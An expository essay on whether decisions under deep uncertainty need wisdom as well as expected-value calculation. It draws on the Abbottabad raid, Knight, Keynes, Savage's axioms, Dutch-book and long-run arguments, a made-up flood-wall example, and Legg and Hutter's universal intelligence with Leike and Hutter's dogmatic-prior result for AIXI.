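# Whether good decisions under deep uncertainty need wisdom as well as intelligence

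## The question and its terms

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm or machine) should choose between acts when it is unsure of their consequences. Its best-known rule, expected-value maximisation, is to list the possible outcomes of each act, give each outcome a probability and a value, and choose the act with the highest average value, weighted by probability. The rule works well at a roulette table, but its usefulness is much less clear when nobody can list the outcomes or when the probabilities have no basis in evidence. Many decisions about war, finance and public policy seem to be of this kind. On one view, they call for more of the same skill, meaning better lists, probabilities and arithmetic. On another, they also need what people have traditionally called wisdom.

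In the spring of 2011 President Barack Obama faced a decision of this kind when he had to choose whether to attack a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where American intelligence officers suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, collected the published accounts of what his advisers told him. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60 per cent. Most of the others settled near 80, and a few went as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". The advisers had all seen much the same evidence. Morell was cautious after taking part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction nine years earlier, and the lowest figure came from a "Red Team"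 whose job was to argue against the case.

Obama also could not wait for his advisers to agree. According to the 9/11 Memorial's *The President Considers*, surveillance could not confirm that bin Laden was in the compound, and officials worried that the secret would leak. Bombing would endanger the neighbours, and a drone strike might kill whoever was inside without establishing who it was. Obama sent in a team of Navy SEALs, who found and killed bin Laden.

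### Two answers

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist, think that the president could have resolved his confusion. They compare disagreeing advisers to two urns that look alike. In one, 40 per cent of the marbles are red; in the other, 80 per cent are; and drawing a red marble wins a prize. Someone who picks an urn blindly has an even chance of each, so the chance of red is ½ × 40 + ½ × 80 = 60 per cent. Betting as if it were lower would mean treating the 40 per cent urn as the more likely pick, though nothing favours either. Similarly, they argue, if the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent deserve equal trust, the president should average them and act on 69 per cent. If some deserve more trust, he should give them more weight, and he should discount the Red Team, whose members had orders to be sceptical. They conclude that a range of probabilities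 always implies a single number, and that advisers who decline to state it leave the president to work it out for himself, probably badly.

By that standard, Obama went wrong when he closed the discussion by calling the odds fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect he was either being too cautious or following the common habit of saying "fifty-fifty" when a question is hard.

The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King begin their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) with the same meeting and come to nearly the opposite view. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay interprets Obama as recognising that he would have to decide without knowing who was in the compound, rather than estimating a probability of 0.5. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". His remarks on television a week after the raid give some support to each reading. In a clip that the public radio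 station WUSF (2014) replayed, he called it "a 55-45 situation", which sounds like an estimate, but he then said that nobody could place bin Laden there definitively, which is closer to Kay's reading.

Friedman and Zeckhauser answer a yes-or-no question, whether bin Laden was in the compound. They explicitly set aside what they call ignorance, where nobody can even define all the possible answers. Kay argues in *Ergodicity* that decision-makers need answers to vaguer questions, such as whether Obama should send in the SEALs at all, and that forecasters who narrow a question until its answer can be checked usually no longer address the important one. An armed raid inside Pakistan had consequences well beyond finding or missing bin Laden, and it is hard to believe that any adviser had a full list of them.

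On the narrow question, Friedman and Zeckhauser seem to be right, though they concede that averaging requires someone to decide how far to trust each adviser, and that every method of doing so is subjective and open to dispute. The whole debate is about whether their advice carries over to the wide question. The success of the raid does not settle this because, as Kay observes, Obama may have judged well or may have been lucky, just as President Carter may only have been unlucky when his attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran failed.

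### Expected value, intelligence and wisdom

Suppose that an act *a* has *n* possible outcomes. Its expected value is

EV(*a*) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *i*, vᵢ is the value of that outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. When the values come from the agent's own scale, on which a second million may be worth less than the first, economists speak of expected utility.

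A simplified version of the Abbottabad decision shows how the formula works. Let *p* be the probability that bin Laden is in the compound. Assume that a raid succeeds if he is there and fails if he is not, and that success has a value of *B*, failure −*C*, and staying away zero. The expected value of the raid is pB − (1 − p)C, which is above zero whenever *p* is greater than C/(B + C). If a failure is half as bad as a success is good, the threshold is one third, and every adviser except those at 30 per cent should favour a raid. If a failure is three times as bad as a success is good, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The advisers then split, and someone who acts on their average of 69 per cent would not raid. So *B* and *C* determine how much a wide spread of probabilities matters. Those values have to come from outside the formula, as does any judgement about whether "there" and "not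 there" were the right outcomes to list.

From here on, intelligence means the ability to find actions that score well on a given objective across many settings. An agent with this ability is an optimiser. A chess program is a narrow optimiser because it does well on one objective in one setting. An able general who could also run a hospital or a bank would be a broader one. Wisdom means good judgement about what to do and what matters, including judgement about the limits of one's own knowledge. Philosophers and psychologists have fuller, conflicting theories of wisdom, but this definition is enough to start with.

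These definitions deliberately leave the answer open. Defining intelligence as whatever produces good decisions would make the optimiser sufficient by stipulation, and defining wisdom as whatever optimisers lack would make the optimiser insufficient by stipulation. Under the definitions used here, wisdom might be intelligence applied to an unusually difficult objective. Or it might include abilities that no amount of skill at scoring well on a *given* objective will supply, such as noticing that the objective is a poor one or that the list of outcomes is too short.

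### From risk to total ignorance

"Uncertainty" covers several conditions, and the two answers differ more in some of them than in others. Most modern discussions start from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure some risks by calculation, as with a perfect die, but need records for others. Nobody can say whether a particular building will burn down, but an insurer that covers many buildings can turn the losses into a steady cost. Similarly, champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and pass the loss on to their customers. Knight thought that most business decisions rest on neither calculation nor records. The situation is close to unique, so there is no group of similar cases to count, and the person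 deciding has to rely on an estimate.

Knight conceded, though, that when someone faces a single case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, which favours the optimiser. The person turns an opinion into something like a fraction and acts on it. A man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the colours were equally likely, even if another man knows that red outnumbers black by three to one. Friedman and Zeckhauser argued something close to this about ninety years later. But Knight also listed the things that make people's dealings with the future turn out differently, and he ended the list with events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

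John Maynard Keynes treated uncertainty as a matter of degree, whereas Knight had divided it sharply from risk. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), Keynes held that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. Far more uncertain were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention will be obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote of these. People still have to act, so they behave as if they had added up the prospective advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. This is the expected-value formula, and Keynes regarded using it in such cases as a polite pretence. A defender of the formula can fairly ask what people should do instead, which Keynes did not say, at least in that passage.

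Knight and Keynes are concerned mainly with missing probabilities. Kay and King add that much else may be missing. Kay names three sources, which often occur together, of what he and King call radical uncertainty. First, the problem may be vague. A forecast of rain somewhere in the United Kingdom tomorrow can be certain to come true and still be useless to someone planning a wedding. Second, it may be impossible to identify all the possible outcomes, as with the American intervention in Afghanistan. Third, the process that produces the outcomes may change, sometimes because people act on their beliefs about it. For example, lenders who trusted past records of mortgage defaults began to lend to people quite unlike the borrowers in those records, so the records stopped being a guide.

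Kay concludes from this that when sensible people know little and others may know more, they decline to bet rather than act on a prior (the probabilities an agent starts from before considering the evidence in hand). Friedman and Zeckhauser have an answer to anyone who claims to have no probability to offer. They would let that person choose between a prize if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year and the same prize for drawing a red marble from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. The person's preference shows whether his probability is above or below 30 per cent, and repeating the choice with different mixes of marbles narrows the range to a number. This answer is good as far as it goes, because a president cannot decline to bet. Leaving the compound alone was also a choice with consequences. But the procedure cannot show that the number has any basis.

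Kay and King use "radical uncertainty" for a wide range of cases. Narrower terms make it easier to see which cases each argument applies to.

- **Risk** is uncertainty in which people know the outcomes and their probabilities.
- **Ambiguity** is uncertainty in which people know the outcomes but the evidence singles out no one set of probabilities. Knight's urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls is an example.
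- **Deep uncertainty** is the general term for cases in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links acts to outcomes.
- **Radical uncertainty** is the extreme case of deep uncertainty, in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes.

Policy analysts needed finer distinctions than these. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) proposed a scale from complete knowledge, which they regard as an unattainable ideal, to complete ignorance. The right-hand column below applies their levels to an imaginary town on a low-lying coast.

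| Level | What people know | In the coastal town |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Everything, precisely | The exact height of every future flood |
| Statistical uncertainty | Enough to describe the uncertainty in statistical terms | Long tide records give the frequency of each water level |
| Scenario uncertainty | A range of possible outcomes, but no way to give each a probability | Several accounts of how far the sea will rise, with no agreed odds |
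| Recognised ignorance | That they do not understand the mechanisms, and have little basis even for scenarios | Engineers know that they cannot say how the seabed will respond |
| Total ignorance | Not even that they do not know | A threat that has never occurred to anyone |

Walker and colleagues divide recognised ignorance into reducible ignorance, which more research might resolve, and irreducible ignorance, which it will not. They also warn analysts against considering only statistical uncertainty, because doing so assumes that the model describes the world reasonably well and that the data fit the circumstances in which people will use the model. If either assumption is false, precise error bars do not capture how uncertain the forecast is.

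The narrower terms map fairly well onto the scale. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) match statistical uncertainty to risk and suggest that ambiguity could cover everything deeper. They would also add a level just below statistical uncertainty, for cases in which the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no exact figure. Unawareness, which means not having thought of a possibility that bears on the decision, belongs below scenario uncertainty, mainly at the bottom of the scale. The advisers' dispute over who was in the compound was a case of ambiguity. Any consequences of a raid that none of them had thought of lay deeper on the scale.

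### What an agent can do about ignorance

An agent that lacks knowledge can try to reduce its ignorance, recognize that ignorance, and act suitably while it remains. People can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

Research, surveillance and better forecasting can reduce ignorance. Friedman and Zeckhauser usefully propose that advisers say how far an estimate might move if more information came in, instead of attaching a vague "medium confidence" to it. A president who hears that another month of surveillance could shift an estimate from 69 per cent to 95 or 20 has a reason to wait, provided that waiting carries little risk. At Abbottabad waiting was risky, and surveillance had stopped producing answers. In another article, based on nearly 400 declassified American intelligence estimates, Friedman and Zeckhauser complain that analysts often try to eliminate uncertainty when they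 should be assessing it.

Knowing that one is ignorant is a separate ability. Knight noted that people's confidence in their judgements is largely independent of how good those judgements are, so a skilled forecaster may be badly wrong about his own skill. More knowledge does not reliably help, because, as Walker and colleagues point out, research on a complicated system can increase uncertainty by uncovering difficulties that nobody had suspected. The person who has studied the coast longest may have the best reasons to doubt the forecast. An agent at the level of total ignorance cannot, by definition, say what it is missing, but it can remember how often it has been surprised before.

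To explain how to act while uncertainty remains, Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between two kinds of voyage. Captain Cook knew enough to chart a course around the globe years in advance. Lewis and Clark, crossing western North America, knew there would be forks in the road but not where or what kind. An expedition like theirs needs a robust plan, which succeeds in a variety of situations, or an adaptive one, which its leaders can easily change along the way. Obama's choice of a raid somewhat resembles such a plan, because a team on the ground would find out who lived in the house, whereas a drone strike on the wrong house might have left him still not knowing.

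A defender of the optimiser can argue that calculation covers all of this. One can calculate the value of further information and, in principle, the chance that one's own estimates are bad. If a flexible plan is better, it will have a higher expected value. The opposing view is that these calculations begin only after someone has noticed that something is missing, and that noticing it takes wisdom. Both sides agree that reducing ignorance is a task for intelligence, but they disagree about whether the rest also requires wisdom.

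### Three walls

Suppose the imaginary town must choose between a low flood wall, a high one, and a staged one, which starts fairly low but has foundations strong enough for the town to raise it later. The table gives the total cost of each choice, in millions, counting both construction and flood damage.

| | Mild seas | Moderate seas | Severe seas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 60 | 200 |
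| High wall | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Staged wall | 30 | 60 | 110 |

These numbers are made up to illustrate the arguments and are not evidence for any of them. Another wall could be the better choice if raising the wall later cost more or a severe flood destroyed less.

No wall is cheapest in every case, so the choice depends on the probabilities. If mild, moderate and severe seas have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the expected cost of the low wall is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 63 million. The high wall costs 80 million in every case, and the staged wall has the lowest expected cost, at 55 million. With probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the low wall has the lowest expected cost, at 27 million against 38.5 million for the staged wall. With probabilities of 10, 10 and 80 per cent, the high wall does, at 80 million against 97 million for the staged wall and 167 million for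 the low wall.

A town with good records and a stable climate could quickly calculate which of the three walls to build, but if a town's experts cannot agree on the odds, the same calculation can support any of the three, depending on which odds it uses. Both towns also assume that the table's three columns cover everything the sea might do. They are treating their problem as what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, one whose possibilities people can list in advance.

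## What expected-value maximisation offers and what it must be given

There are good arguments that the town should calculate expected value, even if the same calculation can support any of three walls and the probabilities are only opinions. The best known rests on a theorem Savage published in 1954. Another concerns bettors whom a bookmaker can exploit, and an older one concerns long-run averages.

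### Savage's theorem

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* describes a decision in terms of states (the ways the world might be), consequences, and acts, each of which fixes a consequence for every state. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the five but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away also protects them but may waste a good egg.

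Savage started from preferences between acts, without assuming that the cook has any probabilities in mind, and worked out what follows if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. One axiom is that preferences are complete (for any two acts, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*). Another is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states should make no difference to which act the agent prefers. For example, the low wall and the staged wall both cost 60 million in moderate seas, so the town's preference between them should depend only on what happens in mild and severe seas. It should stay the same if both walls cost 90 million in moderate seas instead. The remaining axioms are more technical. Roughly, they keep the agent's liking for a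 prize separate from the event that brings it, and they ensure that there are enough states to measure probabilities finely.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has, in effect, a single set of probabilities and a utility scale, and always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The person need not do any arithmetic, but behaves as though maximising, as the economist Ken Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved something similar for gambles with known odds, such as roulette. Savage extended the result to gambles like horse races, where nobody knows the odds. His theorem is the best support for Friedman and Zeckhauser's claim that a person's choices between urns and political bets reveal a number.

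### Completeness and the sure-thing principle

Completeness applies to every pair of acts, including imaginary ones. The town would need a preference between the low wall and, for example, a contract that costs 80 million in mild seas and nothing in severe ones. Whether it must have such preferences depends on what a preference is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the axiom holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. If it is a judgement that one option is better, the agent may have no such judgement, for instance because the options involve values it cannot put on one scale.

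Defining preferences as choices saves the axiom but makes the theorem less informative. A council with no view might choose the low wall on Monday and the staged wall on Tuesday. It would have made a choice each time, but no single set of probabilities would fit both. Given the costs in the table, even a firm choice of the low wall implies only that the council treats mild seas as at least 4.5 times as likely as severe ones.

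The sure-thing principle faces a different difficulty, because many people reject its advice after thinking about it. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case. In the usual version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and wins the sum shown, in millions of dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
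| Gamble C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is much larger. But A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. Anyone who obeys the sure-thing principle and prefers A to B must therefore also prefer C to D.

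Savage himself gave the inconsistent answers when he met Allais in Paris, then revised them until they were consistent. Binmore takes this as a good example of how Savage thought people should use the axioms to test their gut feelings against one another and find the ones that need revising.

Someone who keeps the original answers can reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than ordinarily winning nothing. Savage's version of the theory makes it hard to count this disappointment among the consequences, though it would be natural to do so. As the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* explains, his assumptions prevent the theory from treating risk as a consequence of an act, and James Joyce's later theorem drops the assumption responsible. Daniel Ellsberg described choices that also violate the sure-thing principle, in cases where the odds are unknown.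 The principle is a sensible default and often exposes muddled thinking, but it is hard to call everyone who departs from it irrational.

### The bettor who always loses

The betting argument needs fewer assumptions about preferences. Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's beliefs by betting behaviour in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti had the same idea independently, according to *On rereading Savage* (2021). Suppose a town official can buy or sell three tickets. One pays £100 if the seas turn out mild, another if they are moderate and the third if they are severe. If he values them at £60, £30 and £20, a bookmaker can sell him all three for £110. Exactly one will pay out, so he loses £10 whatever the sea does. If he values them at £50, £30 and £10, the bookmaker can buy all three from him for £90 and collect £100. He can rule out this trick, known as a Dutch book, only if his prices follow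 the rules of probability, under which the three must add up to £100.

The argument assumes that the official will take one side of any bet. Binmore wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt obliged to do that. People can also protect themselves by declining to bet, as Kay recommends when others may know more.

The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the three tickets cover everything that could happen. Suppose the official sold his tickets for £90 and the town was then hit by something that fits none of the descriptions, such as a wave from an undersea landslide. No ticket pays, and he keeps the £90. He may have set prices that add up to less than £100 just because he suspects the list is incomplete. A fourth ticket for "anything else" would restore the bookmaker's profit, but the official would then have to find a price for it. Kay is right that the argument is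 compelling only in small worlds, where someone can establish that the loss is certain.

A defender can reply that inconsistent prices are a fault even if no bookmaker exploits them, because they put two values on the same thing. That seems correct, but removing the fault achieves little. A bookmaker can't exploit an official who prices the tickets at £1, £1 and £98, even if the sea has been calm for centuries. Binmore makes the same point about a roulette player who feels lucky and bets accordingly. If she is consistent, Savage's axioms give no reason to prefer the casino's probabilities to hers.

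### The long run

The long-run argument does connect probabilities to the world. Suppose a government must choose walls for 10,000 towns whose seas behave independently, and each town really has a 60 per cent chance of mild seas, a 30 per cent chance of moderate seas and a 10 per cent chance of severe seas. If it builds the low wall everywhere, about a thousand towns will suffer a disaster, but the average cost will almost certainly be close to the expected cost of 44 million per town, compared with 47 million for the staged wall. The average result of many independent gambles tends to be close to their average expected value, so a government that keeps choosing the option with the best expected value will almost certainly do better overall.

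A single town that builds the low wall will pay 10, 60 or 200 million, once, and never the average of 44 million. The outcomes in the other 9,999 towns don't change what it pays. Kay describes large-world problems as typically "ill-defined and unique", so they lack the repetition that the argument depends on. Even real coastal towns would not provide much of it, because they share an ocean and severe seas in one are likely to mean severe seas in most.

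One reply is that everybody makes many different decisions in a lifetime, and luck should even out across them. This is reasonable when the decisions are largely unrelated and have similar stakes, but one very large loss can outweigh all the rest, and a ruinous loss leaves the agent no later decisions to make up for it. Average results over many decisions also depend on the true probabilities, whatever the agent believes. If the government in the example is wrong, and the true probabilities are 40, 40 and 20 per cent, it will pay an average of 68 million for each low wall when staged walls would have cost 58 million. Over 10,000 such decisions, the extra cost would come to about 100 billion.

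Savage's theorem applies even to a decision that is made only once, because it does not require the agent's probabilities to have any link to actual frequencies.

### Two consistent advisers

Suppose the town asks a harbour engineer and a climatologist for probabilities. Both satisfy all of Savage's axioms and calculate without error. The table gives their probabilities and the resulting expected costs, in millions.

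| Adviser | Mild, moderate, severe | Low wall | Staged wall | High wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 44 | 47 | 80 |
| Climatologist | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 68 | 58 | 80 |

The engineer recommends the low wall and the climatologist recommends the staged one because they disagree about how likely mild seas are. Compared with the staged wall, the low wall saves 20 million in mild seas and costs an extra 90 million in severe ones, so it is better only if mild seas are more than 4.5 times as likely as severe seas. The engineer thinks they are six times as likely, and the climatologist thinks they are twice as likely.

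The council could follow Friedman and Zeckhauser and average the two opinions. With equal weights, the staged wall has the lower expected cost, at 52.5 million against 56 million for the low wall. But the low wall wins if the council gives the engineer more than about 77 per cent of the weight. The council must use the engineer's record, data and methods to judge how much weight to give, because neither the axioms nor more computation can settle it.

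Binmore calls this a "thin" notion of rationality because it covers only consistency. He points out that physicists know quantum theory and relativity are inconsistent where they overlap. They keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain, and it would be foolish to give up that accuracy just to be consistent. A fuller account of rationality would have to weigh consistency against accuracy.

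### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage did not claim that his theory covers every decision. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and identified his theory with the first. But he thought it "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or play chess that way, as his son Sam Savage (2020) recounts in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*.

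Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one in which you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them. Savage tried to develop different methods for large worlds in the second half of his book, but Binmore notes that most people who know of the attempt consider it a failure.

Binmore explains why the size of the world matters by describing where Savage thought a prior comes from. In his account, a woman called Alice considers every course that future events might take. For each one, she asks what probabilities her gut would give her after living through it. Her answers will probably clash, so she adjusts them, relying more on the ones she trusts, until they are consistent. Only then can someone work backwards to a single prior from which they all follow. Alice has done the difficult thinking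 before the calculation begins, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, merely saves her from having to remember all her answers.

If Binmore is right, many of Savage's followers have the process backwards. They give Alice a prior at the start and update it by Bayes' rule. In a large world she cannot complete the preparation, because she cannot consider in advance the implications of events she has never thought of. When one of them occurs, she may have good reason to rethink her probabilities from scratch, which the rule does not allow. Binmore compares insisting on the rule everywhere to insisting that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. Greek surveyors would have found this true of any triangle they could measure on the ground, but it is false of a triangle that covers a large part of the earth. These limits are not a reason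 to discard Euclid's geometry or Savage's theory.

Sam Savage accepts that modelling a large world like a small one is naive, but he defends small models. He compares them to paper aeroplanes, which teach lessons about flight although they cannot carry passengers. Similarly, an accountant must know that one plus one is two, even though knowing it is not enough to make someone a good accountant. Savage's example of good practice is William Perry, a mathematician who became American defence secretary. Perry said that he never had the time or data at the Pentagon to build a mathematical model of a difficult problem, but that his training made him think differently. This is a persuasive defence of learning probability, but it also implies that Perry needed a skill he did not learn from modelling, which was knowing when not to build a model.

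The statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) similarly regards an expected-utility analysis in *Savage Revisited* as an argument by analogy, sometimes convincing and sometimes not, which compares a real decision to a gambler's in a game of chance. The analogy is excellent for a fire insurer with good records and much weaker for Obama's choice about the raid.

### Acts, states, values and a prior

An optimiser needs someone to supply four things: acts, states, values and a prior. In the town's case, the acts are the three walls. Somebody had to think of the staged wall, and moving the town inland is not on the list. The states are the three kinds of sea. The values are costs in millions, so a resident's drowning counts only if someone has put a monetary value on it. The advisers reached their probabilities by combining their priors with their evidence.

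The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make the same point about the standard theory, in which the decision-maker faces a predetermined set of acts, has a specified objective, and must list the possible states in advance. They divide the decision into two steps. The easy step is to discard any act that is never better than some other act and sometimes worse. A wall that cost 90 million whatever the sea did would be discarded, because the high wall always costs 80. The hard step is choosing among the remaining acts, which include all three of the town's walls. Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no uniquely best way to do this, and they quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with a best rule "rare and uninteresting".

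Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, defends a version of expected-utility reasoning that allows for incomplete lists of options and consequences. He describes an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well. It counts the costs of drilling and pumping, the extra water, and the effect on local prices. Then someone realises that the deeper well may lower the water table under neighbouring villages. The agency now has a different problem and a new option, paying for a groundwater survey.

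Hammond's agent therefore works in a cycle. It decides, discards the parts of its model that no longer apply, enriches what is left, and calculates again. Where the model stops, the agent estimates how good the position is, as chess programs do when they cannot search to the end of the game. Hammond grants that a model which leaves out significant possibilities can lead the agent to disaster. He also says that, in simple enough models, every part of the cycle except the enriching is routine. The proposal seems sound as a description of good practice, but it relies heavily on the agent noticing what the model lacks.

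Even unlimited computing power would not supply the prior. Suppose the town has an unlimited computer but no evidence about the sea. The traditional advice, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Giving each of the three kinds of sea a probability of one third makes the expected costs 90 million for the low wall, 80 million for the high wall and about 67 million for the staged wall. But an engineer might divide severe seas into those caused by storms, by a steady rise or by both. That makes five possibilities, three of them severe. With a probability of one fifth each, the expected costs are 134 million for the low wall, 80 million for the high wall and 84 million for the staged wall. The recommendation changes from the staged wall to the high wall, although nobody has learned anything about the sea.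 More computation would not settle which list of possibilities to use.

Binmore does not object to priors that have worked well in similar problems. Many statisticians choose priors this way, and it makes sense when similar problems exist. The difficulty arises when the agent is expected to find a prior by reason alone.

### A prior over every possible environment

The most ambitious attempt to do so comes from the theory of artificial intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is close to the meaning it has had here. They then turn the definition into a formula:

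Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

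The weights 2^(−K(μ)) act as a prior, and Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone predicts 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but intelligence tests do not reward that answer.

The formula deals with the problem of the incomplete list in a very general way, although nobody can compute K exactly. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to exist. The mathematics makes simplicity precise, but only relative to the choice of programming language, or more exactly of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment that a short program can describe in one language may need a longer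 one in another. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes all complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language. This is reassuring for an agent that only predicts, because changing the language changes the number of its errors only by a constant, but not for an agent that acts.

### The optimiser that never explores

Marcus Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score on this kind of measure. It starts with a prior over all computable environments, updates it perfectly and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, which makes it a good test of what unlimited calculation can do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad prior, which they call dogmatic, can make AIXI follow almost any rule of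 behaviour indefinitely, however poor.

The construction uses a small number ε, say 0.01, and a scale from 0 for the worst possible future to 1 for the best.

1. Choose any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, for example "never leave this room". It can be a bad rule, as long as it earns a little reward.
2. Imagine a trap world. It looks exactly like what the agent would ordinarily expect for as long as the agent obeys the rule. The first time the agent breaks the rule, all reward stops for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
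3. Build a new prior that gives the trap world a weight of 1/2 and the agent's ordinary prior a weight of ε/2. As shares of the total, these are about 99 per cent and 1 per cent. No computable environment has a probability of zero.
4. Let the agent obey the rule and observe what happens. The trap world and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees counts for or against the trap. Its probability stays at 99 per cent.
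5. Compare the agent's options. Suppose that obeying is worth 0.05. Disobeying is worth 0 if the trap is real and at most 1 if it is not, which gives an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01. The agent obeys.

The agent faces the same comparison at every later step and reaches the same result. It will consider breaking the rule only if its prospects under the rule fall to about 0.01, because then it has little to lose. Opening the door might in fact bring a reward of 1, but the agent will never find out. Its reasoning contains no error, since someone who really was 99 per cent sure that opening the door meant permanent ruin would be right to keep it shut.

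Leike and Hutter show that in a task where the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can hold it to a rule that gets only one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. They also show that for any rule a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a prior that makes the rule almost as intelligent as possible. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can also score close to the minimum when someone measures its intelligence with a different prior. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective, since it depends on the choice of machine. A later version of the proof, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result to a different class of environments by giving each environment its own hellish twin.

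This does not mean that real optimisers are likely to be dogmatic, since Leike and Hutter built their prior for the purpose and call the machines behind it unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller looked for one by examining how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the mathematical solution he sought does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can easily simulate some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Most people would think it absurd to be 99 per cent sure of the trap world, but AIXI cannot reject it as absurd because it uses its prior to judge what is absurd.

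### When evidence corrects a prior

The usual defence of priors is that a bad one does not matter for long, because evidence will correct it. Suppose damaging storms come in one year out of ten on a calm coast and three out of ten on a rough one. The engineer puts the chance that the town's coast is rough at 10 per cent and the climatologist puts it at 50. After ten years with three storms, Bayes' rule takes the engineer to 34 per cent and the climatologist to 82. After fifty years with fifteen storms, both are above 99 per cent. If the coast is rough, they have converged on the truth.

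This is a strong reply, and for a fire insurer it is nearly decisive. But it works only if the prior assigns some probability to the truth, the agent keeps getting feedback, and the agent survives its mistakes.

An adviser who gives zero probability to the coast being rough will stay at zero however many storms hit, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability and any multiple of zero is zero. Binmore notes that the standard convergence theorems assume a finite list of states, each with a positive probability. Even then, the speed of convergence depends on the prior, and a town that must build this year cannot wait fifty years for its advisers to agree.

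The dogmatic prior shows that giving the truth some weight is not enough. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive probability and still stays in its room, because it never receives the evidence that would change its beliefs. Leike and Hutter point out that it does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may remain wrong about the results of other actions.

More evidence of the same kind may not help even when an agent is eager to learn. Dominitz and Manski study identification problems, which do not shrink as a sample grows. In July 2025 about 67 per cent of households responded to the Current Population Survey, a large American government survey. Suppose that half of the respondents to a survey with that response rate say yes to some question. The true share of households that would say yes could be anywhere from about 34 per cent, if all the nonrespondents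 would say no, to about 66 per cent, if they would all say yes. A survey ten times the size with the same response rate would leave the same range. Researchers usually get a single estimate by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents, and the result is only as credible as that assumption. A Bayesian can put a prior over the possible assumptions instead, but Dominitz and Manski say there is commonly little credible basis for choosing a prior.

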